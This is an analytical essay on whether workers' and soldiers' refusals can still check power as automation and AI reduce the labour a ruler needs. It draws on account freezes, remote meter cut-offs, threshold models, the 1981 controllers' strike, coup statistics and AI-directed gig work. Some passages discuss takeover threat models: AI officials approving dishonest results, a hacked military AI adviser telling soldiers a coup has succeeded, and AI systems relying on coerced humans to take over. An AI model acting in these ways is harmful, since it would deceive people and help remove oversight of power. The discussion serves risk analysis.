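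An official told the Parliament of Canada that financial firms froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth a total of about C$8 million. A bankers' association lawyer said in testimony posted on openparliament.ca that the six largest banks, which had more than 60 million customers, froze 180 accounts.

To freeze the accounts, police officers still had to compile a list and bank employees had to apply it. Any of them could have refused, but they worked at desks under a legal order and, unlike a tow truck driver, didn't have to face the protesters. There were also few enough of them that a bank could easily have given the job to someone else.

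The freezes may have persuaded some people to go home, but it is unclear how much they contributed to ending the protest. A few days later, police cleared central Ottawa in a large operation, arresting nearly 200 people and having dozens of vehicles towed. If freezing accounts had been the government's only option, the trucks might have stayed much longer.

Bank representatives told the House of Commons of Canada that the banks started unfreezing accounts after the police told them that the people concerned were no longer involved. The order had no rules for unfreezing accounts. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led a public inquiry, criticized this omission, according to Canada Local News' *Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest* (2023). The freezes also affected people with no connection to the protest who shared an account with someone on the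 list. Rouleau called this clearly unjust but thought it was unavoidable.

Judges disagree about whether the emergency powers were lawful. Rouleau concluded that the government had met the legal threshold for using them, according to CTV News' *9 things you might have missed in the Emergencies Act inquiry report*. In January 2024, a Federal Court judge ruled that it had not, and faulted it for not requiring "some objective standard" before banks froze accounts, according to meadowlakeNOW. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with him in January 2026. According to the summary of its decision, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the order was unconstitutional because it made banks disclose customers' property without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*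 (2026).

The emergency lasted nine days, and the first ruling against it took almost two years. A tow truck driver's refusal has an effect the same day, but courts are usually too slow to interrupt an action that takes effect within hours, though their rulings may deter a government from repeating it.

### Devices that carry out commands

Some digital commands have a direct physical effect because a device is already in place to carry them out. Many smart electricity meters, for example, contain a switch that can cut off a home's power. When the electricity company decides to disconnect a home, its computer sends a coded message over a radio or mobile phone network. The meter checks that the message is genuine and opens the switch. Before such meters existed, a worker had to drive to the house and could decide to leave the power on after finding a sick child or a breathing machine there.

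British energy suppliers have moved customers to prepayment, which cuts off the supply when the credit runs out, both by installing new meters and by switching smart meters remotely. In 2022, they used court warrants to install about 94,000 prepayment meters in the homes of customers who owed them money. In February 2023, an undercover newspaper reporter described how a British Gas contractor's agents had forced their way into vulnerable people's homes, and the suppliers soon suspended these forced installations. They could already switch a smart meter to prepayment from an office, without anybody entering the home or seeing who lived there. The regulator's later rules cover remote switching as well.

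Vehicles can have similar controls. By 2014, American lenders had equipped about two million cars with devices that could stop the engine from starting if the borrower missed payments. In 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, more than a thousand kilometers away. When the thieves tried to use it there, they found it had been locked remotely.

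Electronic locks work similarly. When Twitter dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees in November 2022, it closed its offices for the day and suspended everyone's door cards, so it didn't need guards to turn people away.

People install and repair all of these devices, and they could refuse. But a meter is usually installed to measure electricity use, and the order to cut someone off may come ten years later. An installer who wanted to prevent this would have to refuse before the device had harmed anyone, and persuade most other installers to do the same.

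Most of these devices can only take something away or keep people out. A lock can stop a tenant from entering but can't remove one who is already inside. A disabled car stays in the driveway until someone tows it. People can also get around some devices. A household can use a generator, and a skilled mechanic may be able to bypass an engine lock.

People who work with devices can also enforce a decision without knowing its purpose. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red COVID-19 health codes to more than 1,300 people, many of whom wanted to protest because rural banks had frozen their savings. A red code barred them from trains and public buildings and could lead to quarantine. Staff who checked codes at a station saw only the color, so they had no reason to think they were stopping a protest. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

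### Whether paperwork rests on force in the end

One objection is that none of these orders would work without armed people to enforce them. If a dismissed official stays at her desk, someone has to carry her out. The American legal scholar Robert Cover made a similar point about courts in a 1986 essay. A convicted defendant usually walks to prison quietly, but only because he knows guards will drag him there if he doesn't. On this view, police and soldiers keep their power to refuse even if a computer makes all the decisions.

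Cover's example also shows why that power is less useful than it sounds. Because most defendants walk without being dragged, a few guards can move many of them. Suppose a government orders 400,000 people to leave their homes and has 100 police teams, each able to evict two households a day. If 1 percent of the people refuse, and everyone who refuses lives alone, the teams can evict them all in 20 working days. If half refuse, it takes 1,000 working days, or about four years. The amount of force a government needs therefore depends on how many people comply without being forced.

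Mass disobedience can restore the need for human hands. When Britain introduced the poll tax, a flat-rate local tax, in 1989 and 1990, millions of people didn't pay. Councils had to take each of them to court before they could deduct the money from wages or send bailiffs, and the courts were soon overwhelmed. In 1991 the government announced that it would replace the tax. Nonpayment contributed to that decision, as did the tax's unpopularity with voters and riots in London.

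Australians could not easily have defeated Robodebt by refusing to pay, because the government was already paying many of them benefits or owed them tax refunds, and it kept part of that money. A bank can likewise carry out an order to freeze an account without the customer's compliance, because it already holds the savings. By contrast, people living in a house or standing in a square occupy the space the government wants, so it needs other people to remove them.

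Force still has a role when an organization only withholds something. A customer whose account is frozen can't take the money from the vault, partly because the police protect banks. But the police do this every day for good reasons, and to help the customer they would have to stop protecting banks altogether, which very few officers would want to do.

### Removing checks on a leader

A head of state would not need military robots to dismantle the checks on their power while working within the political system, a process Forethought calls backsliding. In extreme cases, the leader eventually dissolves the legislature and rules alone.

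Forethought is especially concerned about institutions meant to limit a leader, such as electoral commissions. If AI systems loyal to the leader replaced a commission's staff, it would still publish results, but nobody in it would refuse to approve a dishonest result. A leader with sole access to the best AI could also use it to find loopholes in the constitution, win over allies and spread targeted disinformation, all of which can be done through documents and messages.

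Governments have weakened such checks without AI. In 2012, Hungary lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed more than 200 judges, about a tenth of the total. Hungary's constitutional court and the EU's highest court both ruled against the change that year, but others had already filled many of the senior posts.

Hungary's government had a large parliamentary majority and needed many lawyers and officials to carry out its program. AI could reduce the number of people such a government needs to persuade. AI can't supply the majority, although Forethought thinks it might help a leader win one. Forethought's 2025 report is about systems that would surpass top human experts in political strategy, and nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably win elections. The danger of loyal AI officials is easier to establish, because approving a dishonest result doesn't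 take exceptional ability.

AI could also affect soldiers without replacing them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers plotting a coup hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers could still refuse, but each would believe that the others had accepted the coup.

A leader who has removed these checks may eventually need police or soldiers to deal with protests, and they might refuse. But the soldiers who refused orders in Algiers and Moscow could point to an elected president who had told them to refuse. If a leader has already replaced the judges and the electoral commission, soldiers who doubt an order will have a harder time finding anyone with the authority to declare it illegal.

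## Whether a small loyal workforce is enough

Even a leader who has replaced the judges and the electoral commission will sometimes need people to do physical work. But the leader needs only as many willing people as the work takes, and automation lowers that number.

### Counting the loyal

As a hypothetical example, suppose a project once took 10,000 people, but machines can now do 95 percent of the work, so it takes 500. If the organization can recruit from 50,000 people and 2 percent of them are reliably loyal, it has 1,000 loyal recruits, twice as many as it needs. If machines could do only 80 percent of the work, the project would take 2,000 people, and the organization would be 1,000 loyal workers short.

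| Share of the work machines can do | People the project takes | Share of the 50,000 who must be loyal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 95% | 500 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.2% |

In this example, the organization has enough loyal people once machines can do 90 percent of the work. The human check on the project could therefore disappear over a few years of technical progress, even if people were just as willing to refuse as before.

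The table treats all the jobs as alike. Suppose 20 of the 500 are for high-voltage electricians, and 1 percent of the people in the pool have that training. If electricians are as likely to be loyal as anyone else, the pool contains about ten loyal electricians. The project would stall even though the pool had hundreds more loyal people than there were jobs, unless the organization spent years training some of them or paid other electricians enough to change their minds.

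The organization also has to find out who is loyal. Suppose its background check passes 90 percent of loyal people and 5 percent of the rest. Of the 50,000 candidates, 900 loyal people and 2,450 others would pass, so nearly three quarters of them would be unreliable. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave 810 loyal people and about 120 others. If the organization hired 500 of these at random, roughly 65 would be unreliable.

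AI could make loyalty checks cheaper by reading every candidate's messages. But it would have trouble predicting how people will respond to an order unlike any they have had before, because they may not know that themselves.

### The chance that somebody refuses

If each worker independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of *n* workers refuses is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18 percent for 20 workers and more than 99 percent for 500.

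A workforce of 500 can still be useful to the organization. On average only five of them will refuse, and if the jobs are interchangeable, the organization can hire a few extra people. With 515 workers for 500 jobs, the chance of ending up short is about 1 in 10,000.

A single refusal stops the work only if it comes from someone in a pivotal post, such as the one engineer who knows how to restart a plant. If 20 of the 500 posts are pivotal, the chance that at least one person in them refuses is 18 percent. The organization can reduce this risk by training a deputy for each pivotal post. The work would then stop only if someone in a pivotal post and their deputy both refused, and the chance of that happening in at least one of the 20 posts is about 0.2 percent.

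Any worker on a secret project might stop it by calling a journalist, even someone who loads trucks and couldn't stop it by staying home. A group preparing a coup therefore has a strong reason to stay small, and Forethought is concerned that AI could develop weapons for such a group without any human workers who might expose it.

A 1 percent chance of each person refusing would be too high an estimate for a workforce chosen for its loyalty. If that chance were 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one refusal among 500 people would be 39 percent.

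Real workers don't decide independently. An organization that recruits from one party, family or regiment gets people who tend to react in the same way. In the extreme case, where all 500 always make the same choice, the chance of any refusal would be the same as for one person, but if one refused, all 500 would, and the deputies would be no help. Hiring similar people therefore makes small refusals rarer but leaves the organization more exposed to a large one.

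### How one refusal spreads

People also decide whether to refuse by watching each other. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, which brings in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

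Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with somebody whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so this almost identical crowd has one rioter instead of 100.

Granovetter also applied the model to strikes, because it is risky to be one of only a few strikers. Teachers without tenure, for example, should have higher thresholds than tenured teachers. It is similarly risky to be one of only a few people who refuse an order.

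In general, let *F(x)* be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *x*, and let *r(t)* be the share who have joined by step *t*. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins at the next step:

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

If 60 percent of people have joined so far, the share who have joined by the next step is *F*(60%), the share whose thresholds are 60 percent or less. The process stops when *F(r) = r*, because nobody else's threshold has been reached.

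Small differences in how much people's thresholds vary can greatly change how many refuse. Granovetter also considered a group of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is 12, only about 4 people end up refusing, but if it is 13, nearly all of them do.

An employer could use this to prevent many refusals by removing only a few people. In Granovetter's first crowd, if the one person with a threshold of 0 were removed, none of the other 99 would act. Removing that person after they refused might also work, if the employer did it before anyone else noticed the refusal.

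But the 99 would be no more loyal than before. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does, and a workforce that has never refused an order may have lacked someone to go first. The first refusal could come from outside the workforce, for instance if soldiers heard that another unit had stayed in its barracks.

The outcome depends on how many others each person thinks have refused, and both sides can lie about that. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a common tactic from Singh's book on coups. The plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others have agreed. According to a War on the Rocks review of the book, Yeltsin and his allies used misinformation during the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow to convince people that soldiers and officers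 were abandoning the plotters in great numbers, which made the plotters hesitate.

Workers imitate each other's refusals, so it is hard to say whether a small workforce is safer for a ruler than a large one. A small group is less likely to contain someone willing to refuse first. But if people respond to the share of their colleagues who refuse, one refusal in a team of ten has as much effect as 50 refusals in a workforce of 500.

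### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The United States government once ran its air traffic control system for months with about a third of the usual staff. On August 3, 1981, most of the country's controllers went on strike for higher pay, a 32-hour week and better pensions. Their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration, estimates that about 12,300 of the union's 15,000 members walked out, according to the aviation magazine Airways.

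Federal employees had no right to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave the striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return to work. About 1,650 did, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute* by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz. The government dismissed the rest, about 11,400 people. They made up two thirds of the workforce, which numbered 17,272 according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a report by the NTSB, the American transportation safety agency.

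Butterworth and colleagues describe who did the work instead:

- about 3,000 supervisors
- about 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike
- about 900 military controllers

The armed forces had about 10,000 controllers of their own, and Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported during the strike that they could lend up to 700 with little effect on military flights.

At first, the strike grounded about 35 percent of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights. Two days later, the FAA told airlines to cancel about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, though total traffic fell by much less than half. NTSB investigators found in August and September that the system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike.

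The replacements worked about 60 hours a week. If the old workforce had averaged 40, the smaller one worked roughly half as many hours in total while handling about four fifths of the traffic. This was possible partly because airlines spread their flights more evenly over the day and pilots watched more carefully for other aircraft. The FAA had also believed before the strike that it employed more controllers than it needed, according to *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony to Congress by an official of its auditing agency, the General Accounting Office.

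Full recovery took much longer. The FAA lifted the last of its special restrictions on traffic in December 1983, 28 months after the strike began. It had 13,200 fully qualified controllers before the strike and about 3,400 afterwards. By September 1985, it still had only about 8,300, McLure reported. In September 1990, it had 10,800, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan*.

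More than 45,000 people applied to the agency's training school within four weeks, but only 58 percent of those hired passed the course, and many others failed or left during on-the-job training. Before the strike, a controller had needed four to five years to qualify fully. The government halved this period by waiving a rule about time in each grade. Even so, by the time McLure testified, the center that handles high-altitude traffic around New York had replaced only 57 of the 243 fully qualified controllers it had lost.

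The small workforce handled traffic safely enough while there were fewer flights. In 1981, the NTSB concluded that the FAA had kept the system running without compromising its basic procedures. By 1986, traffic around New York had reached record levels, and a consultant for the GAO judged that the national system was less safe than before the strike. The GAO recommended restricting traffic again until the FAA had enough qualified staff.

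The strikers were right that their skills were hard to replace, since the government took about a decade to rebuild them. They lost because the government could run most flights without them for long enough to train replacements. If a third of the staff can keep most of the work going, strikers who need to win within weeks gain little from having skills that take years to learn.

The case is less encouraging for a government that wants to do something its own supervisors find wrong. The controllers' demands were about their jobs, so a supervisor could work through the strike without helping to harm anyone. Most pilots also opposed the strike. If the government had ordered controllers to guide aircraft on a mission that most of them considered criminal, some supervisors might have refused too. Only a few refusals would have left the reserve short.

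### Taking a capital and governing a country

Some coups have succeeded with very few soldiers. Baynham gives three examples in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa*. In Ghana in 1966, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah. In 1960, Joseph Mobutu took control of the Congo's capital with 200 men. In December 1967, 60 paratroopers removed General Christophe Soglo, the president of Dahomey (now Benin).

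These examples leave out plotters who gathered 60 men and failed. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. The three countries were also newly independent, with small armies and weak institutions. Still, the examples show that a small army can change a government, even without the support of most of its soldiers.

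Keeping order in a country takes far more people. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) compared the number of soldiers and police in several places with the size of the population. He thought population size was a better guide to the force needed than the number of rebels, because most of the force has to protect and supervise ordinary people.

| Place | Soldiers and police per 1,000 people |
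|---|---|
| United States, ordinary policing in 1993 | 2.3 |
| American zone of Germany after the Second World War | 2.2 |
| Cambodia under the United Nations, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | about 20 |

Ghana had about eight million people in 1966, or 16,000 for every soldier who took part in the coup. Policing the country at the United States' ratio of police to population would have taken about 18,000 people, and controlling it at the ratio Britain used in Malaya would have taken about 160,000.

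The highest figures in the table, 20 per 1,000, equal 2 percent of the population. A ruler who faced that much resistance and could rely on only 2 percent of the people would need all of them, including the children, to serve as soldiers or police.

The figures also understate how many soldiers an intervening army needs, because soldiers take turns. With six-month tours and a third of the army deployed, each soldier gets a year at home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that keeping 10 soldiers per 1,000 people in a single city of one million could occupy about a quarter of the regular infantry battalions the United States Army had in 1995. A ruler using soldiers who live in the city wouldn't need to rotate them, but they might be less willing to act against their neighbors.

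Quinlivan called his cases suggestive, and the ratio of force to population in them varies about ninefold. He also considered a large force necessary but not sufficient. The Dupuy Institute, a military research group, later analyzed 83 postwar conflicts and found that outcomes closely followed the number of troops per insurgent, and that governments with more than ten nearly always won. If that pattern holds, a ruler who faces few insurgents can manage with a small force even in a large country. But the analysis was about defeating insurgents, and a ruler also needs police to deal with crime, crowds and everyday disobedience.

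All these cases predate the spread of drones and AI surveillance. If machines could do 80 percent of enforcement work, controlling a country of ten million people at Malaya's ratio would take 40,000 people instead of 200,000. That reduction is uncertain because machines are still worst at searching homes and detaining people, which take up much of the labor.

People plotting a coup need the rest of the army to do nothing, so a soldier who stays in barracks helps them. But once they are in power, they need people to collect taxes, run trains and treat the sick, so anyone who does nothing is a problem for them.

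Most people go back to work after a military takeover. Baynham notes that by 1975, 28 of the 42 members of the Organization of African Unity had military or partly military governments. Their leaders used the clerks and engineers already there rather than bringing in thousands of loyal ones. These workers needed their wages and had little reason to think that refusing to work would bring the old government back.

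A small loyal workforce can be enough to govern as long as most others carry on as usual. If they don't, AI might replace the clerks, but train drivers and nurses would still have to come to work.

### How many people AI needs

In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee discuss how many people it takes to keep AI systems running. Cotra thinks it matters greatly whether the answer is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She worries that AI systems might try to take over from humanity. If they needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, they could rely on those they coerced or who willingly took their side. The same reasoning applies to a human ruler with obedient AI.

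Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee seems to agree. Nobody has made a careful count. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole process of producing AI, work out what people and machines each do, and track how many people it still requires.

If 2 percent of a national workforce of 100 million were loyal to an organization, it could recruit two million loyal workers. That would be far too few if tens of millions were needed to work alongside AI, but twenty times as many as necessary if the number needed fell to 100,000.

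Lee doubted that the number of workers needed would fall to the thousands before robots could do everything. If AI needed only a thousand people's labor, he argued, it could use poor humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Cotra replied that she was thinking of millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining tasks. Lee still found this implausible because the remaining tasks, like those at the mine in Chile, are too scattered for a few thousand people to cover. He didn't know whether the total would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

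A loyal workforce is harder to assemble when the work is scattered. Suppose the remaining tasks are spread over 10,000 sites, and each site needs one person there at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers, so the organization needs 42,000 loyal workers. It also needs them near the sites. If 100 people near a remote mine can do the job and 2 percent of them are loyal, the mine has only two of the roughly four loyal workers it needs. Loyal people in the capital can fill the gap only if some of them are willing to move.

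However, an organization might not need all 10,000 sites. It could shut the least useful ones, use stockpiles, or buy materials from a country where people don't object to selling them. Cotra's tens of millions also include many people who will never get an order they have reason to refuse, such as power plant workers who supply homes as well as data centers. Her number is a good measure of how far AI is from running without people, but a ruler would have to persuade fewer people than that.

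### What keeps loyalists loyal, and what they can demand

Rulers have tried to keep small groups of supporters loyal by paying them well, housing them apart from everyone else, and involving them in crimes for which a new government would punish them. They have also chosen people who would lose everything if the government fell, as Bahrain did when it recruited police from abroad. Saddam Hussein gave many of Iraq's most sensitive security posts to relatives and people from around his home town of Tikrit, and he ran several security services that watched the army and one another.

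These methods can't stop supporters from using their position. The 60 paratroopers in Dahomey belonged to a force that President Soglo was relying on. Baynham recounts that Soglo had tried to use the army to break workers' strikes, and that Major Maurice Kouandété, who disliked such work, used his troops to depose him. Two years later Kouandété overthrew another president. Baynham also writes that a coup weakens discipline. Officers who seize power have trouble persuading their juniors to keep rules they broke themselves, so one coup often leads to another.

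Loyalists' bargaining power depends on how many of them could do the same job. Game theorists measure this kind of power with the Shapley value, which is the average value a participant adds by joining a project, taken over every order in which the participants could join. If a ruler needs all ten technicians, the eleven people are equally essential, and each gets one eleventh of the value. If any one of the ten would be enough, the ruler gets about 91 percent, and each technician gets less than 1 percent.

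An organization that trained deputies to protect itself from refusals would also save money. But it could not always train them, because they would have to be loyal too, and each additional person who knew how to stop the work would be another person to watch.

Loyalists often use their power to benefit themselves rather than the public. In the year 193, the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Rome's emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and then sold the throne to the highest bidder. The winner, Didius Julianus, ruled for about two months before Septimius Severus marched on Rome with an army from the Danube. The guard's power to choose an emperor ended when Severus dismissed all its members and replaced them with men from his own legions.

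Forethought points out that someone who took power with human help could later replace even their closest allies with AI systems. This makes those allies harder to recruit in the first place. A leader can promise a general a comfortable future in return for support, but will have no practical reason to keep the promise once machines can do the general's job. Paying in advance solves only part of the problem, because a leader with an army of machines could take the money back.

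Loyalists who expect machines to replace them have good reason to refuse to cooperate while the leader still needs them, or at least to delay the machines. But they would have to trust each other to do it. A leader who suspected them could offer a generous reward to the first few who reported the others, and might not need many reports because the group is small.

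## Workers directed by AI or working at a distance

An organization that can't find enough loyal people may still get its work done by people who aren't loyal to it. It can divide the work so that nobody who does it knows its purpose, which weakens the premise that enough people would refuse. It can also have an AI system direct workers at every step so that almost anyone could take over, which weakens the premise that it can't replace them in time. Teleoperation weakens both premises. People who operate robots from another country are less likely to know anyone the work affects, and if some refuse, the organization can hire others wherever there is a good internet connection.

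### Work whose purpose nobody sees

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. They were separating uranium, and most of them learned what it was for when the news of Hiroshima came out.

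Their ignorance may not have changed much, because they knew they were doing war work and generally supported the war. Of the scientists who did know about the bomb, only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left for reasons of conscience, after it became clear that Germany wasn't close to building one.

The project also needed many scientists, officers and managers who understood it, because somebody had to divide up the work and combine the results. Any of them could have refused or talked, and a few passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If an AI system did this instead, the organization might have no employee who understood the whole project. The system might object, but only if its training allowed it to.

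Ignorance also weakens the fear of prosecution, which is one reason people refuse illegal orders. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that criminal liability generally depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness. A worker who saw only a harmless errand has none of these. The person who gave the AI system its goal may not have foreseen the instruction it wrote, so courts might have trouble holding anyone responsible.

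### RentAHuman

The commentary is about RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, can hire people. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened it in February 2026. An agent can search profiles by place and skill, post a task and choose an applicant. The worker sends back proof, such as a photo. RentAHuman holds the payment until the customer approves the work.

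Far more people have signed up for RentAHuman than it has work for. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the site had more than 590,000 people signed up and about 11,300 tasks, or one task for every 52 people. Tani said that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job went to a different person, fewer than one in a hundred of those signed up had found work there.

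The number of separate tasks was probably much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found only 303 public listings on February 20. A single listing can have places for hundreds of workers, and these 303 had 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of tasks the site's homepage advertised that day. The press figures therefore probably counted places. People had submitted 50,953 applications but filled only 295 places. Customers had marked 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker. Direct bookings, which don't need a public listing, may explain part of the difference from Tani's figure.

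In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched the site again on May 31 and found 980 listings, more than half of them already canceled. Two competing sites had one listing in total. By December, RentAHuman had more than 787,000 profiles, only about 11,000 more than JURIST had reported in July.

It is hard to tell how many of the customers are AI agents. After removing advertisements and similar listings, YeckehZaare was left with 779 tasks, of which 87 percent were labeled "human" and 9 percent were labeled as coming from an agent or bot. These labels are weak evidence, because in February the site had labeled 300 of 303 listings as human, including all 99 that came through connections meant for software. But Liteplo also told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people post most of the tasks. Slightly less than half of the 779 tasks required physical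 action.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money on the site for two days and made nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him when he offered to work for only $5 an hour. He applied to post about a podcast for $10 and never heard back. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a taxi to collect flyers to put up for 50 cents each, but his contact changed the meeting place on the way, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. All these tasks advertised AI startups.

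Agents also have trouble checking what they have paid for. Wilkins's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human* describes an agent that offered a man in Mexico $270 to return a lobster to the sea. The agent couldn't see photos or video, so its operators described his footage to it. It then scolded him because the footage didn't show the moment of release. He complained that nobody had paid him, but the operators said they had sent the money.

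Some tasks have been more useful. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer when it was running low, Semafor reported. Companies also use the site to collect recordings of household chores for training robots, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, so some workers are helping to build machines that could replace them.

The site offers some evidence that people will do work without knowing its purpose. One listing in Porto, Portugal, offered €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Somebody did it, although the listing gave no reason for the task. But walking in circles is harmless, so we can infer little from this about how people would respond to an unexplained task that looked dangerous or cruel.

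Anyone who refuses a simple errand would be easy to replace, since there were about four applications for every place in February. People who refuse skilled work or work at remote sites would be harder to replace. Signing up is free, and the 787,000 people who have done so are spread over more than 100 countries, so there may be nobody near a particular mine. A project that depended on these workers would also need them to turn up on time, which matters less for a task like holding a sign.

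### Cameras and earpieces

In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed AI-directed labor on a much larger scale. Cotra asked about AI systems that relied on unskilled workers wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras. The AI would have all the expertise, so it wouldn't need specialists like those in today's chip factories. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though it would take tens of millions of workers rather than the thousand she suggested. He hoped people wouldn't put up with a society in which an AI model made all the high-level decisions and they did exactly what it told them through their earpieces.

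If AI could direct untrained workers well enough through an earpiece, many skilled workers would lose their leverage long before robots could do their jobs. An employer might put a former accountant in an electrician's job within a week, instead of waiting years for an apprentice to qualify.

Untrained people can sometimes do skilled work under instruction. In May 2022, the pilot of a small plane over Florida became too ill to fly, and a passenger with no pilot training landed it while an air traffic controller told him what to do over the radio. A controller can describe which lever to pull, but a good weld also takes practice, and a mistake on live cables may kill a worker before anyone can correct it. AI direction would therefore help most in jobs where the hard part is knowing what to do, such as finding the fault in a machine, and least in jobs where the hard part is the physical movement.

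Employers have simplified jobs before, and it didn't always weaken workers. Henry Ford's assembly line split car making into tasks that a new employee could learn quickly. People disliked the work so much that in 1913 the company had to hire several times as many workers as it employed at any one time, and the next year it more than doubled basic pay to $5 a day. Workers at General Motors were about as easy to replace, but in the winter of 1936–37 they occupied factories in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days. Replacements couldn't get in, and other plants ran out of parts. The governor sent the National Guard but wouldn't use it to remove the strikers, and the company recognized their union.

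Workers who take instructions from an AI through earpieces could occupy a factory too. Planning the occupation would be harder for them, because their employer could listen through the same equipment.

### The tenfold estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI-directed labor could raise total physical output about tenfold before robots replaced the workers. It reaches this figure by multiplying three factors:

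| Factor | Increase | Basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | Part of the difference comes from strength and practice |
| Better-run organizations | about 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm | Top firms may also have better machines, locations and staff |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | Office workers whom AI displaces take manual jobs | They need tools, machines and materials |

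The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down. It calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

The factors also overlap. If top firms do well partly because they hire the best workers, the estimate counts part of that advantage twice. The last factor assumes that twice as many people produce twice as much, but they would have to share the existing equipment until someone built more. In a common economic model, output is proportional to labor raised to the power 0.6, so doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If AI also achieved only half of the other two gains, making workers 1.5 times and organizations twice as productive, total output would still rise to about 4.5 times its current level.

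The first two factors matter most for the human check. If each worker produced six times as much, a project that now takes 500 people would take about 83, and a leader would need to find far fewer people willing to do it. Each refusal would reduce output by six times as much, but only until a replacement put on the earpiece and took over.

Forethought suggests that workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could monitor and advise them as they worked. This would make it harder for them to go slow unnoticed, as a drone overhead does for soldiers. A system that had monitored thousands of similar repairs could probably detect whether a mechanic was stalling.

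Forethought expects this stage to come before fully automated factories because it needs only better AI, not new kinds of robot. It could in principle spread quickly, though Forethought thinks this will depend on regulation and how well people adapt. It will also depend on whether workers agree to wear the cameras. Skilled workers have the most leverage before they agree, because the recordings could help train their replacements.

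### Operating robots from another country

Since 2022, the Japanese company Telexistence has put shelf-stocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo. Employees of another company, Astro Robotics, monitor them day and night from Manila. When a robot drops a can, a worker may put on a virtual reality headset and use joysticks to help recover it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. About 60 people do this work for $250 to $315 a month and intervene about 4 percent of the time, Slashdot reported in a summary with the same title. Japan is short of workers but has been cautious about immigration, and this arrangement lets stores use foreign labor without bringing workers into the country.

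One person can supervise up to about 50 of these robots, according to the French-language site Aruco. The staffing suggests a lower number in practice. Sixty people working 40-hour weeks can keep about 14 on duty around the clock, so if every store has one robot, each person on duty supervises about 21.

Driverless cars have a similar arrangement. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that about 70 people at a time were assisting its fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. The workers, some of whom are in the Philippines, answer queries that the driving software sends in ambiguous situations, but they don't steer the cars.

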